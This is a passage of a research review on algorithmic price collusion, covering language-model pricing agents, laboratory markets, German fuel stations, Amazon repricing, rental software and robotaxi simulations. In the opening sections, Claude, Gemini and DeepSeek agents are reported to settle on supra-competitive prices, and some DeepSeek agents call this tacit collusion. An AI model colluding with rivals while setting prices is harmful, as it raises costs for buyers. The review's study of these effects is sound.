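Claude firms agreed on a single price within 10 to 15 periods, always between 1.75 and 2.25. Gemini firms usually did much the same, but in four runs they stayed at their opening price of 3.00, where each earned less than half the competitive profit. Half of the DeepSeek runs ended near the competitive price after the firms undercut each other a cent at a time. GPT firms' prices mostly drifted to between 2.80 and 3.20 and never settled. Their Δ was negative because their prices were too high, not because they competed, and their customers were worse off than under a monopoly.

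Opening prices explain much of the difference between Gemini and Claude. Every Gemini firm opened at 3.00 and every Claude firm at 2.50. Prices generally fell over the first 30 periods, and then both models almost stopped changing them. After that, when a rival newly undercut a firm, the firm lowered its price in the next period only 22% of the time for Gemini and 18% for Claude. Prices seem to have stayed high mainly because these models stopped reacting, which doesn't easily fit Harrington's definition of collusion. The agents' notes don't show clearly whether they were colluding either, since DeepSeek agents described their resting price as tacit collusion even in runs where it was close to the competitive level.

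In the mixed markets, Gemini usually led prices up. Adding two Gemini firms to a market with two DeepSeek firms brought Δ to 0.73, compared with 0.24 for DeepSeek alone, and Gemini with Claude was the most profitable combination. Claude did not have the same effect on DeepSeek. Δ averaged 0.31 across all mixed markets and 0.40 across the single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence for each pairing is also weak, because none of the effects remained significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons. Prices dropped most clearly in the market with all four models, where they ended near the competitive level in half the runs.

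The model that led prices up did not earn the most. In the markets with Gemini and DeepSeek, the Gemini firms charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek firms 1.79. This difference gave the DeepSeek firms a Δ of 0.87 and the Gemini firms 0.59. Across the six pairings, DeepSeek out-earned Claude, Claude out-earned Gemini, and all three out-earned GPT. Lee reports the same order for the market with all four models, but Claude's Δ in that market was higher than DeepSeek's, at 0.16 compared with 0.12.

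Fish and colleagues saw the same disadvantage for the higher-priced agent when they mixed their two wordings. A leader can avoid it by cutting its price later, as the larger DeepSeek-based model did against the smaller one.

### Whether differences protect buyers

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* concludes that differences between agents usually weaken collusion, while Lee concludes that mixing models does not do so by itself. The two studies disagree partly because they use different baselines. Lee compares a mixed market with the average of the single-model markets it combines, while the *Fragility* experiments compare a mixed pair with two patient agents, the pair that charged high prices.

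By Lee's standard, mixing patient and impatient agents has almost no effect on price. Two patient agents charged 1.80 and two impatient agents charged 1.47, an average of 1.64, while the mixed pair charged 1.62. With GPT-5 mini, the mixed pair charged 2.00, much more than the 1.68 average for pairs with equal patience. Buyers gain when a mixed pair replaces two patient sellers and lose when it replaces two impatient ones.

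The studies also varied different factors. Patience and data affect whether an agent has a reason to keep its price high and whether it can follow a rival's price increases. Lee's firms all had the same goal and information, so the differences lay in each model's opening price and when it stopped reacting. Gemini and Claude behaved similarly enough for prices to settle at a high level. This fits Cao and Hu's suggestion that models from rival providers may share a tendency towards high prices, although the results for GPT and DeepSeek show that this tendency is far from universal.

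Both studies found that an erratic competitor keeps prices from settling. That competitor was the Q-learning program in the *Fragility* experiments and GPT-5 nano in Lee's. But prices that don't settle aren't necessarily low, since they averaged 2.06 in the markets with Gemini and GPT.

The number of sellers seems to matter less than which model they use. Four DeepSeek-based agents in the *Fragility* experiments set prices 42% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price, while Lee's four Claude firms got 80% of the way. Models from the same provider can also behave differently. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini both kept prices high in two-firm markets, but GPT-5 nano drifted without settling in Lee's four-firm market. These experiments differed in wording and in how much reasoning the models did, so the model alone may not explain the contrast. A firm that switches to a cheaper model from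 the same provider could still change prices across its market, even with the same instructions.

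## Laboratory markets with human price setters

How much buyers lose when software sets prices depends on what people would have charged instead. The simulations compare the software's prices with the competitive price, but human sellers often charge more than that too. Economists measure human pricing by paying volunteers to run firms in a laboratory market. They can keep demand, costs and information the same and change only who sets the prices, so a systematic difference in prices must come from that change. Data from real markets rarely allow such a clean comparison.

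### People and algorithms in the same market

In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Werner (2025) puts people and Q-learning programs into one simple market. Two or three firms sell an identical product that costs nothing to make. Every round, 60 computerised buyers each buy one unit from the cheapest firm, as long as it charges no more than 4. Firms that tie for the lowest price split the buyers. Prices are whole numbers from 0 to 5. The monopoly price is 4, and Werner uses 1 as the competitive price.

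The programs learned by competing against each other in 10 million simulated markets for each market size, much as in Calvano and colleagues' study. Werner then picked the program a firm would most want to install. Its expected profits had to be high in every situation, and it had to make few mistakes against its training partners. The program follows a version of win-stay, lose-shift. It charges 4 if all firms charged 4 or all charged 1 in the last round, and it charges 1 in nearly all other cases.

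The 313 human participants came from the University of Düsseldorf's pool of volunteers and took part online in 2021. They were spread across five types of market, and two further types contained only algorithms. Each participant played three games, each against new people. After every round, the game had a 5% chance of ending, which gives players the same reason to care about the future as a discount factor of 0.95. The market price is the lowest price on offer, and the table shows its average.

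| Who sets the prices | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| People, first game | 2.14 | 1.57 |
| People, second game | 2.75 | 1.95 |
| People, third game | 2.84 | 2.40 |
| Algorithms, after training | 3.97 | 2.26 |

With two firms, algorithms charged significantly more than people in every game. With three, they charged significantly more in the first two games but not in the third (p = 0.98).

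The two-firm algorithms kept prices 2.97 above the competitive level, while people in their third game reached 1.84 above it. Replacing experienced people with algorithms therefore accounts for only 38% of the increase, but it reduces buyers' surplus from about 70 per round to less than 2. That surplus is 60 × (4 − price), which comes to 180 at the competitive price.

Using 1 as the competitive price may make the two-firm markets look more collusive than they are. A shared price of 2 is also an equilibrium with two firms, because undercutting to 1 doubles a firm's sales but halves its price, leaving its revenue unchanged. Measured against a competitive price of 2, people in their first game were barely colluding.

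The comparison also favours the algorithms, because it compares their prices after training with the prices of people who were still learning. In the settings behind the two-firm result, the chance that a program picks a random price halves only about every 69 million rounds, so a firm could train such a program only in a simulation. The three-firm average of 2.26 likewise comes from the settings that produced the best program. Across all the settings Werner tried, 53% of three-firm programs learned to charge the competitive price whatever their rivals did.

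### More firms

Human collusion becomes rare as the number of firms grows. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier experiments and ran new ones in which two to five firms chose how much to produce. Two firms sometimes colluded, while three tended to produce the competitive (Nash) quantity. Groups of four or five never colluded, and some produced so much that the price fell almost to cost.

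These experiments were short, and people might need more time to learn to cooperate. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 periods and confirmed an earlier finding that two-firm markets slowly become more collusive. None of their four-firm markets became permanently collusive, and average output stayed above the competitive quantity. Short experiments with two firms may therefore understate the prices experienced people would charge, and so overstate the harm from replacing them with software.

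It is less clear how well these results carry over to professional pricing teams. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* summarises later studies, most of which also found more collusion with fewer firms. In one study, groups of two firms colluded more often than groups of three, but the difference was not significant among the managers who took part.

Algorithms' prices also fall as firms are added. In Werner's market, adding a third firm lowered the algorithms' average price by 1.72, compared with 0.44 for people in their third game. Calvano and colleagues had found the opposite pattern.

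Differences in how much a firm gains by undercutting may explain part of this disagreement. In Werner's market, the cheapest firm takes every buyer, so a firm that undercuts the monopoly price raises its profit for one round by 50% with one rival and by 125% with two. In Calvano and colleagues' market, some customers stay with the more expensive product, and the gains calculated from the demand formula are about 22% and 50%. Adding a third firm therefore increases the gain from undercutting in both markets, but by much more in Werner's.

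Werner did not test markets with four or more firms, where human collusion usually breaks down. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that collusion among language models declined with more than three sellers, but in Lee's experiment, four firms run by Claude kept prices most of the way to the monopoly level. Experiments with people therefore don't guarantee that a market with four firms is safe from collusion when software sets the prices.

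### People competing against algorithms

Firms in the same market may not all use pricing software. Werner studied such mixed markets by having people compete against the chosen program, which had stopped learning. Participants knew which firms used it, but not what rule it followed. Each algorithm's profits went to a participant who made no decisions, so undercutting the algorithm still cost that person money. The averages below cover all three games.

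| Market | Average price |
|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 |
| One person, one algorithm | 2.61 |
| Two algorithms | 3.97 |
| Three people | 1.86 |
| Two people, one algorithm | 1.32 |
| One person, two algorithms | 2.48 |
| Three algorithms | 2.26 |

In two-firm markets, replacing one person with an algorithm did not change prices significantly, and prices rose only when both firms used an algorithm. In three-firm markets, a single algorithm seems to have lowered prices. The evidence is weak (p = 0.07), partly because each side of the comparison had only seven independent groups of participants. Adding a second algorithm raised prices significantly.

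The low price with two people and one algorithm follows from the program's rule. Once all three firms have charged 1, the program tries 4, but it returns to 1 unless both people also charge 4 in the same round. The two people could not communicate, and most pairs never managed this.

People who faced the algorithms alone could learn to exploit them. With two algorithms as rivals, a person who charges 3 while they charge 4 takes the whole market and earns 180. The algorithms charge 1 in the next round as punishment, and if the person also charges 1, each firm earns 20. The algorithms then return to 4, and the person can repeat the cycle. It earns an average of 100 per round, compared with 80 from always charging 4. Against a single algorithm, the cycle averages 105, compared with 120 from always charging 4. Werner estimates that 29% of participants followed the cycle in both kinds of market,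 even though it earned them less against a single algorithm.

Normann and Sternberg (2021) found in *Human-Algorithm Interaction* that a single algorithm can also raise prices. Their 309 participants played in three-firm markets where each firm could charge only 60 or 100. In some markets, a program based on tit-for-tat ran one of the firms. It charged 100 in the first round. After that, it always charged 100 if both rivals had just done so, half the time if one had, and never if neither had.

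Normann and Sternberg also varied what participants knew. Some knew whether an algorithm was present, and others knew only that there was a 50% chance of one. The table shows how often firms chose the high price in the middle rounds of the third and last game.

| What participants knew | Three people | Two people, one algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an algorithm was present | 28% | 38% |
| Only that there was a 50% chance | 22% | 51% |

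The algorithm had a significant effect among participants who were unsure whether they faced one, but not among those who knew. When both groups were combined, the effect was significant in the second and third games. Knowing made no significant difference in itself, so the algorithm's behaviour probably mattered more than people's expectations of it. Those expectations were often wrong, as uncertain participants put the chance that they had faced an algorithm at 58% on average when they had not, and at 46% when they had.

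When only one rival charges the high price, the tit-for-tat program may join in, whereas Werner's program responds with punishment. One algorithm in a market of people can therefore push prices in either direction, depending on its rule. Having only two prices to choose from may also have made coordination easier. *Hybrid collusion*, an earlier version of Normann and Sternberg's paper, also tested four-firm markets and found no significant effect.

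The firm that used the tit-for-tat program earned significantly less than its human rivals, even though the program helped raise everyone's profits. Each firm would therefore prefer a rival to install the program first.

### Letting people choose the software

Both experiments fixed in advance which firms used an algorithm. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) let participants choose whether to use one. They used Werner's two-firm market and algorithm with 300 participants, divided equally among three versions. In the first, people set all the prices. In the second, participants could hand over their pricing to the algorithm for a whole game. In the third, they could have the algorithm recommend prices and override them at any time.

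| Version | Average price, first game | Average price, fifth game |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm available | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Full delegation possible | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| Recommendations possible | 2.09 | 2.22 |

By the fifth game, prices were significantly lower in both versions with an algorithm than in the version without one. Participants had plenty of reason to use the algorithm, since they had practised against it and seen its past results, and two firms that both delegated always reached the monopoly price. Between 45% and 86% of participants adopted the algorithm, depending on the version and the game, but adoption fell as they gained experience.

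Under full delegation, about half of the markets ended up with one person facing one algorithm. In 35% of these mixed markets, the person repeatedly undercut the algorithm in the same two-round cycle that Werner had seen. Participants who delegated earned about 21 per round in these markets, compared with 90 in the other mixed markets, so those who were undercut had little reason to delegate again.

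The undercutters lost money too, and Normann and colleagues suggest that they wanted to beat their opponent. In this experiment, a perfect undercutting cycle cost only 15 units per round compared with cooperation, or about 11 cents, and only if that game was drawn for payment. Beating a rival this way would cost a firm with millions at stake far more, so this result may not carry over to real markets.

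The recommendations failed instead because most participants accepted the algorithm's help but often ignored its advice. After a price cut, the algorithm advises both firms to charge 1 and recommends 4 again only once both have done so. Participants often charged more than 1 at this stage, so a punishment that should have lasted one round lasted 1.9 rounds on average and up to 21. When the algorithm recommended 4, participants who overrode it charged 2.2 less on average. Managers who can overrule their software might undermine collusion in the same way, even if they usually follow its advice.

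### People and language models

People seem to behave differently when they know they face a language model. Schneier on Security's *Human Trust of AI Agents* describes a paid laboratory experiment in which players try to guess a fraction of the average guess. Participants chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people, and more of them chose zero, the equilibrium answer. The game has no prices or customers to compete for, so the result is little evidence of whether people would undercut a language model.

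In the closest pricing experiment, people and language models did the same task separately. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, had 966 online participants build pricing rules on a dashboard like those that small Amazon sellers use. Each participant chose a starting price, a response to having the lower price and a response to having the higher one. Each pair of participants played five games. Their rules competed for 50 periods in each game, and they could change the rules between games. Prices ranged from 2, the competitive price, to 10, the monopoly price.

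Participants' rules led to an average price of 3.43, only 18% of the way to the monopoly price. A warning about price wars on the dashboard raised the average price by 0.70. Recommending a tit-for-tat rule that started at 10, and letting participants install it with one click, raised the average price by 1.85. Access to a language model that gave neutral advice had no significant effect. The wording and defaults of ordinary pricing tools can therefore raise prices even when people make the decisions.

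Hillenbrand and colleagues then had language models build the rules instead. Llama 3.3, an older model, charged less than people. Two newer models, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5, charged more than people when they reasoned at length before answering, mostly by choosing tit-for-tat rules with high starting prices. In a mixed pool of all the models, with and without this extended reasoning, the average price was 3.55, not significantly different from people's. When both sellers used extended reasoning, the average was 5.20, significantly above people's, but that figure comes from only 15 pairs.

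The models never played against people, so it is unclear whether prices would stay this high against a human rival. Tit-for-tat is at least harder to exploit than Werner's program, because it matches a rival's price cut and stays low until the rival raises its price. A person therefore could not count on it to return to the monopoly price every other round.

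## Observed prices in fuel, online retail and rental housing

Volunteers playing for small sums may not price as firms do, so economists also compare actual prices before and after firms started using pricing software. This is difficult mainly because firms choose when to adopt the software, rarely announce it, and may have other reasons to change their prices at the same time.

### Petrol stations in Germany

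The best-known field study is Assad, Clark and colleagues' *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), which covers German petrol stations. German stations must report every price change to a government database within a minute, and apps and websites pass the new prices on to drivers. Stations can use the same information to watch their rivals. The data in the 2021 draft cover 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. The researchers calculated each station's margin by subtracting tax and the regional wholesale price from the pump price.

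No public record shows which stations use pricing software, so researchers inferred it from changes in the stations' behaviour. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, summarise the method in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023). The team measured how often a station changed its price each day, how quickly it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each of these four measures, they used a statistical test to find the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of those weeks fell within four weeks of each other, and about 20% of stations met this criterion. Most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software seems to have become widely available in Germany.

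Researchers using this method could mistake some other change in pricing policy for new software. The result also depends on which measures they choose. The 2021 draft used three, including the average size of price changes but not oil prices or weather. It classified about 30% of stations as adopters. The suppliers' role is also disputed. Harrington (2024) writes that software from the Danish company a2i Systems was widely adopted in Germany, but a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active there.

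Stations that adopt may also differ from those that don't. A station that has just lost a nearby competitor, for example, might buy software with its extra profit, but it would have raised its margin anyway. The researchers therefore used the behaviour of a station's brand to predict whether the station would adopt. A brand's headquarters can offer training or subsidies, which make its stations more likely to adopt for reasons unrelated to their local markets. Headquarters' decisions are also hidden, so the researchers instead used the share of the brand's stations that appeared to have adopted. With this method, Clark and Ershov report that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

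Using the brand in this way removes the effect of local conditions but not of brand-wide changes. If a brand took control of its stations' prices in 2017 and decided to charge more, many of its stations would change their pricing behaviour at the same time and their margins would rise. The study would attribute both changes to software.

Comparing different kinds of local market gives better evidence that competition changed. If the software only forecast demand better, it should also help stations with no rivals. In the 2021 draft, however, average margins did not change significantly after adoption at stations that were alone in their postcode area, and those stations' highest prices fell. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted. If both did, margins rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or 38%, and pump prices rose by 4 cents per litre, adding €2 to the cost of filling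 a 50-litre tank. The published study also finds that in markets with three stations, margins rise only if all three adopt. Similarly, in Werner's two-firm laboratory markets, prices rose significantly only when algorithms ran both firms.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The estimated rise in margins where all local stations adopted pricing algorithms was 28% in Assad's 2020 working paper, 38% in the 2021 draft and almost 40% in Clark and Ershov's summary. Ershov gave a figure of 30% in a webinar for MSI (2024), a marketing research institute.

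Both stations probably need the software because of speed. A station that has it alone can win customers by undercutting its slower rival. If both have it, each can match a price cut before many drivers notice, so neither gains much by cutting. Consistent with this, the 2021 draft reports that where both stations had adopted the software, each became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut by cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one.

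Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues see this delay as evidence that the programs were learning to collude. If they were, they learned much faster than the programs in most simulations. Commercial software starts by training on past data, which could shorten the process, but it may not be able to learn collusion at all. According to a published description, a2i's algorithm uses a neural network to link prices, traffic and other conditions to results. The description does not mention deliberate experiments. In theory, a program that only learns from rivals' past prices and picks the best price for the current period cannot learn to collude. The delay could also have a simpler cause, such as managers gradually overruling the software less often.

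### Sellers on Amazon

Researchers know much more about how the software works on Amazon. All sellers of the same product share one page, and Amazon features one seller, usually the cheapest, as the default choice. A simple repricing program undercuts the cheapest rival by a small amount until it reaches a minimum price the seller has chosen. If two sellers use such a program, the price soon falls to about the higher of their minimums.

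The companies that sell this software developed "resetting" to avoid such price wars. When the price reaches the minimum, the program raises it back to a high level. A rival that always undercuts by a small amount then automatically raises its price too. Sellers often reset at night, when few people are shopping and a high price loses them few sales.

A small example shows how far this can raise prices. Suppose two sellers with no costs take turns setting a price p, and buyers purchase 20 − p units from the cheaper seller. The first seller always undercuts the second by 1. The second does the same, but resets its price to 16 whenever undercutting would mean charging 4 or less. The first then charges 15, and they undercut each other down to 5 before the next reset. Over the cycle, the lowest price on offer averages about 9.6, close to the 10 a monopolist would charge. Ordinary price competition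 would have pushed it close to zero.

Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* uses data from online retail to measure the effects of repricing software. Sellers that started using it cut their prices by about 17%, and market prices fell by nearly 10%. But when a seller adopted a resetting strategy in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4%. The two effects on market prices would nearly cancel out if they applied in turn to the same product, but they come from different sets of products, so this comparison is only rough.

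Both estimates depend on when sellers turned on repricing. Sellers may do so because they expect tougher competition or want to clear old stock, in which case their prices would have fallen anyway. The sample includes only products with at least one seller that used repricing software, and even among these, price cycles were fairly rare. Musolff predicts that cycles could become much more common and prices could rise significantly if the available software stays the same. That prediction comes from a model in which the average price over a cycle equals the monopoly price, so it assumes that many more sellers will find resetting worthwhile.

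The price cycles resemble those in Klein's simulations, but Klein's programs learned this behaviour, while the Amazon sellers chose it from a menu. Any learning was done by staff at the repricing companies, who noticed that undercutting led to price wars and wrote a rule to end them. The Amazon results therefore show that simple software can raise prices, but they are not evidence that programs learn to collude on their own.

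Software can also affect prices through advertising. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) compares price levels with an index of algorithm use and estimates of shoppers' search costs. The association between algorithm use and prices was more negative where search costs were higher. The paper's model, in which sellers' software sets both prices and advertising bids, had predicted this result. In the model, both sellers and consumers can benefit, for example if the programs bid less for adverts and so lower sellers' costs. However, the data show only a correlation, and products with high search costs may differ in other ways that affect prices.

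### Apartment rents in the United States

Large American landlords often use the same company's pricing software, so the main question about rents is whether it coordinates their prices. Software from RealPage, the dominant supplier, recommends a rent for each type of apartment, and managers reportedly accept 80% to 90% of its recommendations. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) estimates that landlords use one of RealPage's two main programs, YieldStar (with its successor) and LRO, for about 4.2 million apartments. RealPage bought LRO from a competitor in 2017 but kept running it separately.

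RealPage's software estimates how strongly demand responds to rent, and its recommendations depend on whose demand it considers. A single landlord who raises the rent loses tenants to other landlords, but if many landlords raise rents together, tenants have fewer places to go. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that a 1% rise in rent reduces demand for a typical building by 3.26%. If all the large, professionally managed buildings in their data raised rents by 1%, their combined demand would fall by only 1.30%. The software would therefore recommend higher rents if it used the response of its customers as a group than if it used the response of each building. RealPage has not published enough about its method to show which it uses.

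Calder-Wang and Kim had better information on adoption than the German researchers did. They collected it from archived industry surveys, press releases and social media, and combined it with yearly rents and occupancy rates from 2005 to 2019 for 37,216 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings used pricing software. The data list only each building's manager in 2019, so a building that changed managers may appear to have adopted the software earlier than it did. Calder-Wang and Kim argue that this makes the measured effects too small.

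They then tested two explanations, which could both be true. One is responsive pricing, in which the software detects changes in demand sooner than a person would. The other is coordinated pricing, in which the software sets rents to maximise its users' combined profit.

| | In a recession | In a recovery | Where more nearby buildings use the same software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive pricing predicts | Lower rents, higher occupancy | Higher rents, lower occupancy | Rents and occupancy move in the same direction |
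| Coordinated pricing predicts | Higher rents, lower occupancy | Higher rents, lower occupancy | Higher rents, lower occupancy |
| What the data show | Lower rents, higher occupancy | Higher rents, lower occupancy | Higher rents, lower occupancy |

The recession and recovery columns compare buildings that used the software with similar buildings in the same metropolitan area that did not. From 2008 to 2010, landlords using the software charged less than other landlords and filled more apartments. This is good evidence for responsive pricing, because coordination alone would have kept their rents higher.

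The last column compares users of the software in different neighbourhoods. Users charged more and had more empty apartments where more of their neighbours used the same program. Strong local demand could also have raised rents, but it should have reduced vacancies. Neighbours' use of the other program had no significant effect. This pattern suggests coordination, although Calder-Wang and Kim point out that local differences in landlords' costs could produce it too.

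To separate the effects of costs and coordination on rents, the researchers modelled how tenants in ten cities choose between apartments. Given a theory of how landlords set rents, the model predicts each building's mark-up, and subtracting the mark-up from the rent gives the landlord's implied cost. If the theory is right, implied costs should be unrelated to factors that affect competition but not costs, such as how similar nearby buildings are. Before RealPage bought LRO, joint profit maximisation fitted better than independent pricing for the users of each program, but the researchers found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. After the purchase, the test for the combined group was also not significant.

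The result for LRO makes shared data a less likely explanation for the apparent coordination. According to the US Justice Department's complaint against RealPage, which has since been settled, LRO needed less private information from competing landlords than YieldStar did. Yet the test also favoured coordination among LRO users. A shared method of setting rents might be enough to produce coordination without much shared data, or the test might be detecting something else that landlords with the same software have in common.

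Sharing data can also raise rents without collusion, since landlords who know more about demand may each choose a different rent than they otherwise would. A preliminary paper, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues' *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (2026), tries to distinguish this effect from collusion. It works out which landlord costs could explain the observed rents if landlords set them independently, whatever information they had. If no realistic cost could explain a rent, that would suggest landlords were keeping rents high through the threat of punishment.

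### How much coordination adds to rents

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added an average of $25 a month to the rent of each apartment using the software in 2019. This figure is the difference between the mark-ups their model predicts with and without coordination, not an observed rise in rent. They put the total at about $1.5 billion a year, although $25 a month on 4.2 million apartments comes to $1.26 billion.

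The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, published a higher estimate in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024). It put the cost of coordination to tenants at $70 a month per apartment, or 4% of rent, and $3.8 billion across the country in 2023. The Council assumed that landlords using the same software coordinate, citing an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's work, so its estimate is not separate evidence of coordination.

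The Council's technical appendix takes its demand estimates from the 2024 version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study, in which a 1% rise in rent reduced demand by 4.79% for a single building and by 1.93% for all the buildings together. The Council placed each group of software users between these two values according to its share of local apartments. If 20% of apartments in a city used the same program, the response would be about 4.22%. A landlord's most profitable mark-up, as a share of rent, is one divided by this response, so coordination would raise the mark-up from 20.9% to 23.7% of rent. With costs unchanged, rents would rise by 3.7%, close to the Council's national average.

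The more recent estimates of tenants' responses would make the Council's figure larger, implying a rent increase of 6.4% in the same example. Calder-Wang and Kim's $25 is lower partly because their model also predicts where tenants would go. It suggests that 79% of households leaving one of the buildings in their data would move to housing outside the data. So when one landlord raises the rent, other users of the same software gain few of the departing tenants, which limits the benefit of coordinating.

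Nearly full buildings may limit it further, because they have little room for tenants who leave a rival, according to an article published by PYMNTS that draws on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol. The article applies the same argument to mobility platforms. It also notes that landlords sometimes have good reason to leave an apartment empty, because they may be able to charge more for it later. Software that judges this well could raise both rents and vacancies without any coordination. Better judgment alone would not easily explain why the effect was larger where more neighbours used the same program.

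The Council calls its total a lower bound because it leaves out landlords who don't use the software but raise their rents when competitors raise theirs. Leaving them out does lower the total, but it is a lower bound only if landlords using the software coordinate and the Council's formula does not overstate the effect. The Council also had data only for whole metropolitan areas and describes its estimates as approximate.

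### Telling the explanations apart

Higher prices after firms adopt pricing software can come from better forecasting, weaker competition or learned punishment. Better forecasts alone would not easily explain why margins in the German study rose only where every local station adopted the software, or why rents rose and occupancy fell where more neighbours used the same software. Grondin and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about forecasting when they argue that field studies cannot separate the three causes, because a firm may install a better forecasting model and a learning program at the same time.

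Learned punishment is much harder to distinguish from other ways software can weaken competition. In Brown and MacKay's model, one fast firm is enough to raise prices, but margins in the German study did not change when only one station adopted pricing software. A difference in speed alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the German results. Two fast stations that match each other's price cuts could still discourage undercutting, whether their programs learned to match or a programmer wrote the rule, as a programmer did for price resetting on Amazon.

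Price records contain many price cuts, but few are forced, as they are in the simulations. For example, when wholesale costs fall, two competing fuel stations both have reason to lower their prices, and the one that does so second may appear to be retaliating. The German data also contain no sales figures, so they do not show directly whether a price cut was profitable.

The price records also do not show whether neighbouring stations used the same supplier's software. If they did, the German case might be closer to the shared rental software than to programs that learn independently. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities carry out a census of petrol-pricing software to find out.

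## Simulated ride-hailing and robotaxi markets

Researchers have also simulated markets in which robotaxi operators set fares and position their cars, and ride-hailing platforms compete for both drivers and riders.

### Two robotaxi fleets in three cities

Toft and colleagues based their robotaxi market on taxi records from San Francisco, Washington and southern Manhattan. Each simulation covers the hour from 7 to 8 in the evening, and the operators change their fares 20 times. There are 374 cars in San Francisco, 1,096 in Washington and 650 in Manhattan. Either one operator runs all the cars or two operators run half each. Operators set fares as a multiple of the historical taxi fare, up to 2 times that fare. If robotaxis charge the historical fare, half of the potential riders choose them and the rest travel another way.

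The operators use an actor-critic method related to the one Frick used, but their actor picks a target share of idle cars for each district as well as a fare level. A separate calculation finds the cheapest way to move idle cars towards those targets. The programs trained for 150,000 simulated evenings, which would take 411 years in a real city, so an operator would have to train them in a simulator.

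The table shows the averages over ten test runs when the programs controlled both fares and idle cars.

| City | Operators | Fare (historical = 1) | Riders choosing a robotaxi | Riders served | Average wait (minutes) | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | One | 0.88 | 1,686 | 1,274 | 1.6 | $12,286 |
| San Francisco | Two | 0.655 | 2,154 | 1,379 | 1.9 | $10,415 |
| Washington | One | 1.02 | 4,129 | 3,860 | 0.6 | $16,816 |
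| Washington | Two | 0.90 | 5,682 | 4,414 | 1.7 | $13,461 |
| Southern Manhattan | One | 1.02 | 4,420 | 3,528 | 1.7 | $18,504 |
| Southern Manhattan | Two | 0.96 | 5,231 | 3,561 | 2.0 | $17,481 |

Fares in every city were lower with two operators than with one, by 26% in San Francisco, 12% in Washington and 6% in Manhattan. Toft and colleagues put the San Francisco figure at up to 27%, which matches the cheaper operator's fare. If the two operators started pricing like a monopolist, San Francisco fares would rise by 34%, from 0.655 to 0.88. This percentage is larger than the 26% because the same difference is a larger share of the lower fare. The equivalent rises would be 13% in Washington and 6% in Manhattan.

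The large difference in San Francisco appeared only when the programs could also move idle cars. When they controlled only fares, the fare was 0.75 with one operator and 0.72 with two.

Riders gained less from the lower fares than these percentages suggest, because the number of cars was fixed. In Washington, about 1,550 more riders chose a robotaxi when there were two operators, but only about 550 more got one. The others gave up after six minutes or were still waiting when the hour ended. The share of riders left without a car rose from 7% to 22% in Washington, from 24% to 36% in San Francisco and from 20% to 32% in Manhattan.

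Toft and colleagues' results suggest that the extra riders caused the longer waits, although the researchers attribute them to dividing the cars into two fleets. In a version where both operators charged the historical fare and controlled only their idle cars, waits were about the same with two operators as with one, or slightly shorter. But the model may understate how much dividing a fleet lengthens waits, because it doesn't track how far each rider is from the nearest car within a district. *Competitive ride-sourcing market with a third-party integrator* (2020) cites other researchers' argument that competition doesn't necessarily lower fares or benefit society, because dividing riders and drivers between platforms makes them harder to match.

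With two operators, combined profit was 15% lower in San Francisco, 20% lower in Washington and 6% lower in Manhattan. Toft and colleagues report that it fell only 7% in Washington and rose slightly in Manhattan, because they use whichever two-operator version earned the most. In Washington that was the version with fixed fares, where the operators could not compete on price.

### Whether the operators competed fully

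Fares below the monopoly level don't rule out partial collusion. In Manhattan, the two operators charged 0.96 and the monopolist charged 1.02. If the competitive fare is also 0.96, the operators were competing fully, but if it is 0.90, their fare was halfway between the competitive and monopoly fares. Toft and colleagues did not calculate the competitive fare, so their results are not enough to calculate Δ. They also did not force either operator to cut its fare, and they list collusion as a subject for future work.

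The monopoly fare is uncertain too, because a program learned it. When the programs controlled only fares in Manhattan, the two operators earned $18,632 between them, while the monopolist earned $17,004 with the same number of cars. A single owner should have been able to copy the two operators' fares and do at least as well, so the monopolist's program probably did not find the most profitable fares.

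Toft and colleagues also repeated the Manhattan simulations without letting the operators see each other's fares. Fares hardly changed, and combined profit was 1% to 2% higher. If the operators had been keeping fares up by watching for price cuts and retaliating, hiding the fares should have lowered them. But an operator could still have detected a rival's price cut from a drop in its own bookings, and Arslan and colleagues found that programs facing a permanent rival kept prices up even when they couldn't see the rival's prices.

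The design also gives operators little opportunity to punish each other. Every simulated evening starts afresh, so an operator that undercuts its rival at 7:50 faces at most a few minutes of retaliation, whereas real operators could also retaliate the next day.

In the Manhattan simulation, when the programs controlled only fares, one operator charged slightly less at the start of the hour in four busy districts, and the other was cheaper everywhere else. Toft and colleagues interpret this as selective undercutting. The firms might also produce this pattern by dividing the city between them, and average fares cannot distinguish the two explanations.

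### Calculating the competitive fare

Turan and Alizadeh (2020), in *Competition in Electric Autonomous Mobility on Demand Systems*, calculate competitive fares directly. Their operators run electric robotaxis and pay for driving, empty trips and charging. A rider's value for a trip depends on x, how much the rider wants the trip, and y, how much the rider likes operator 1. Both are random amounts between $0 and $50:

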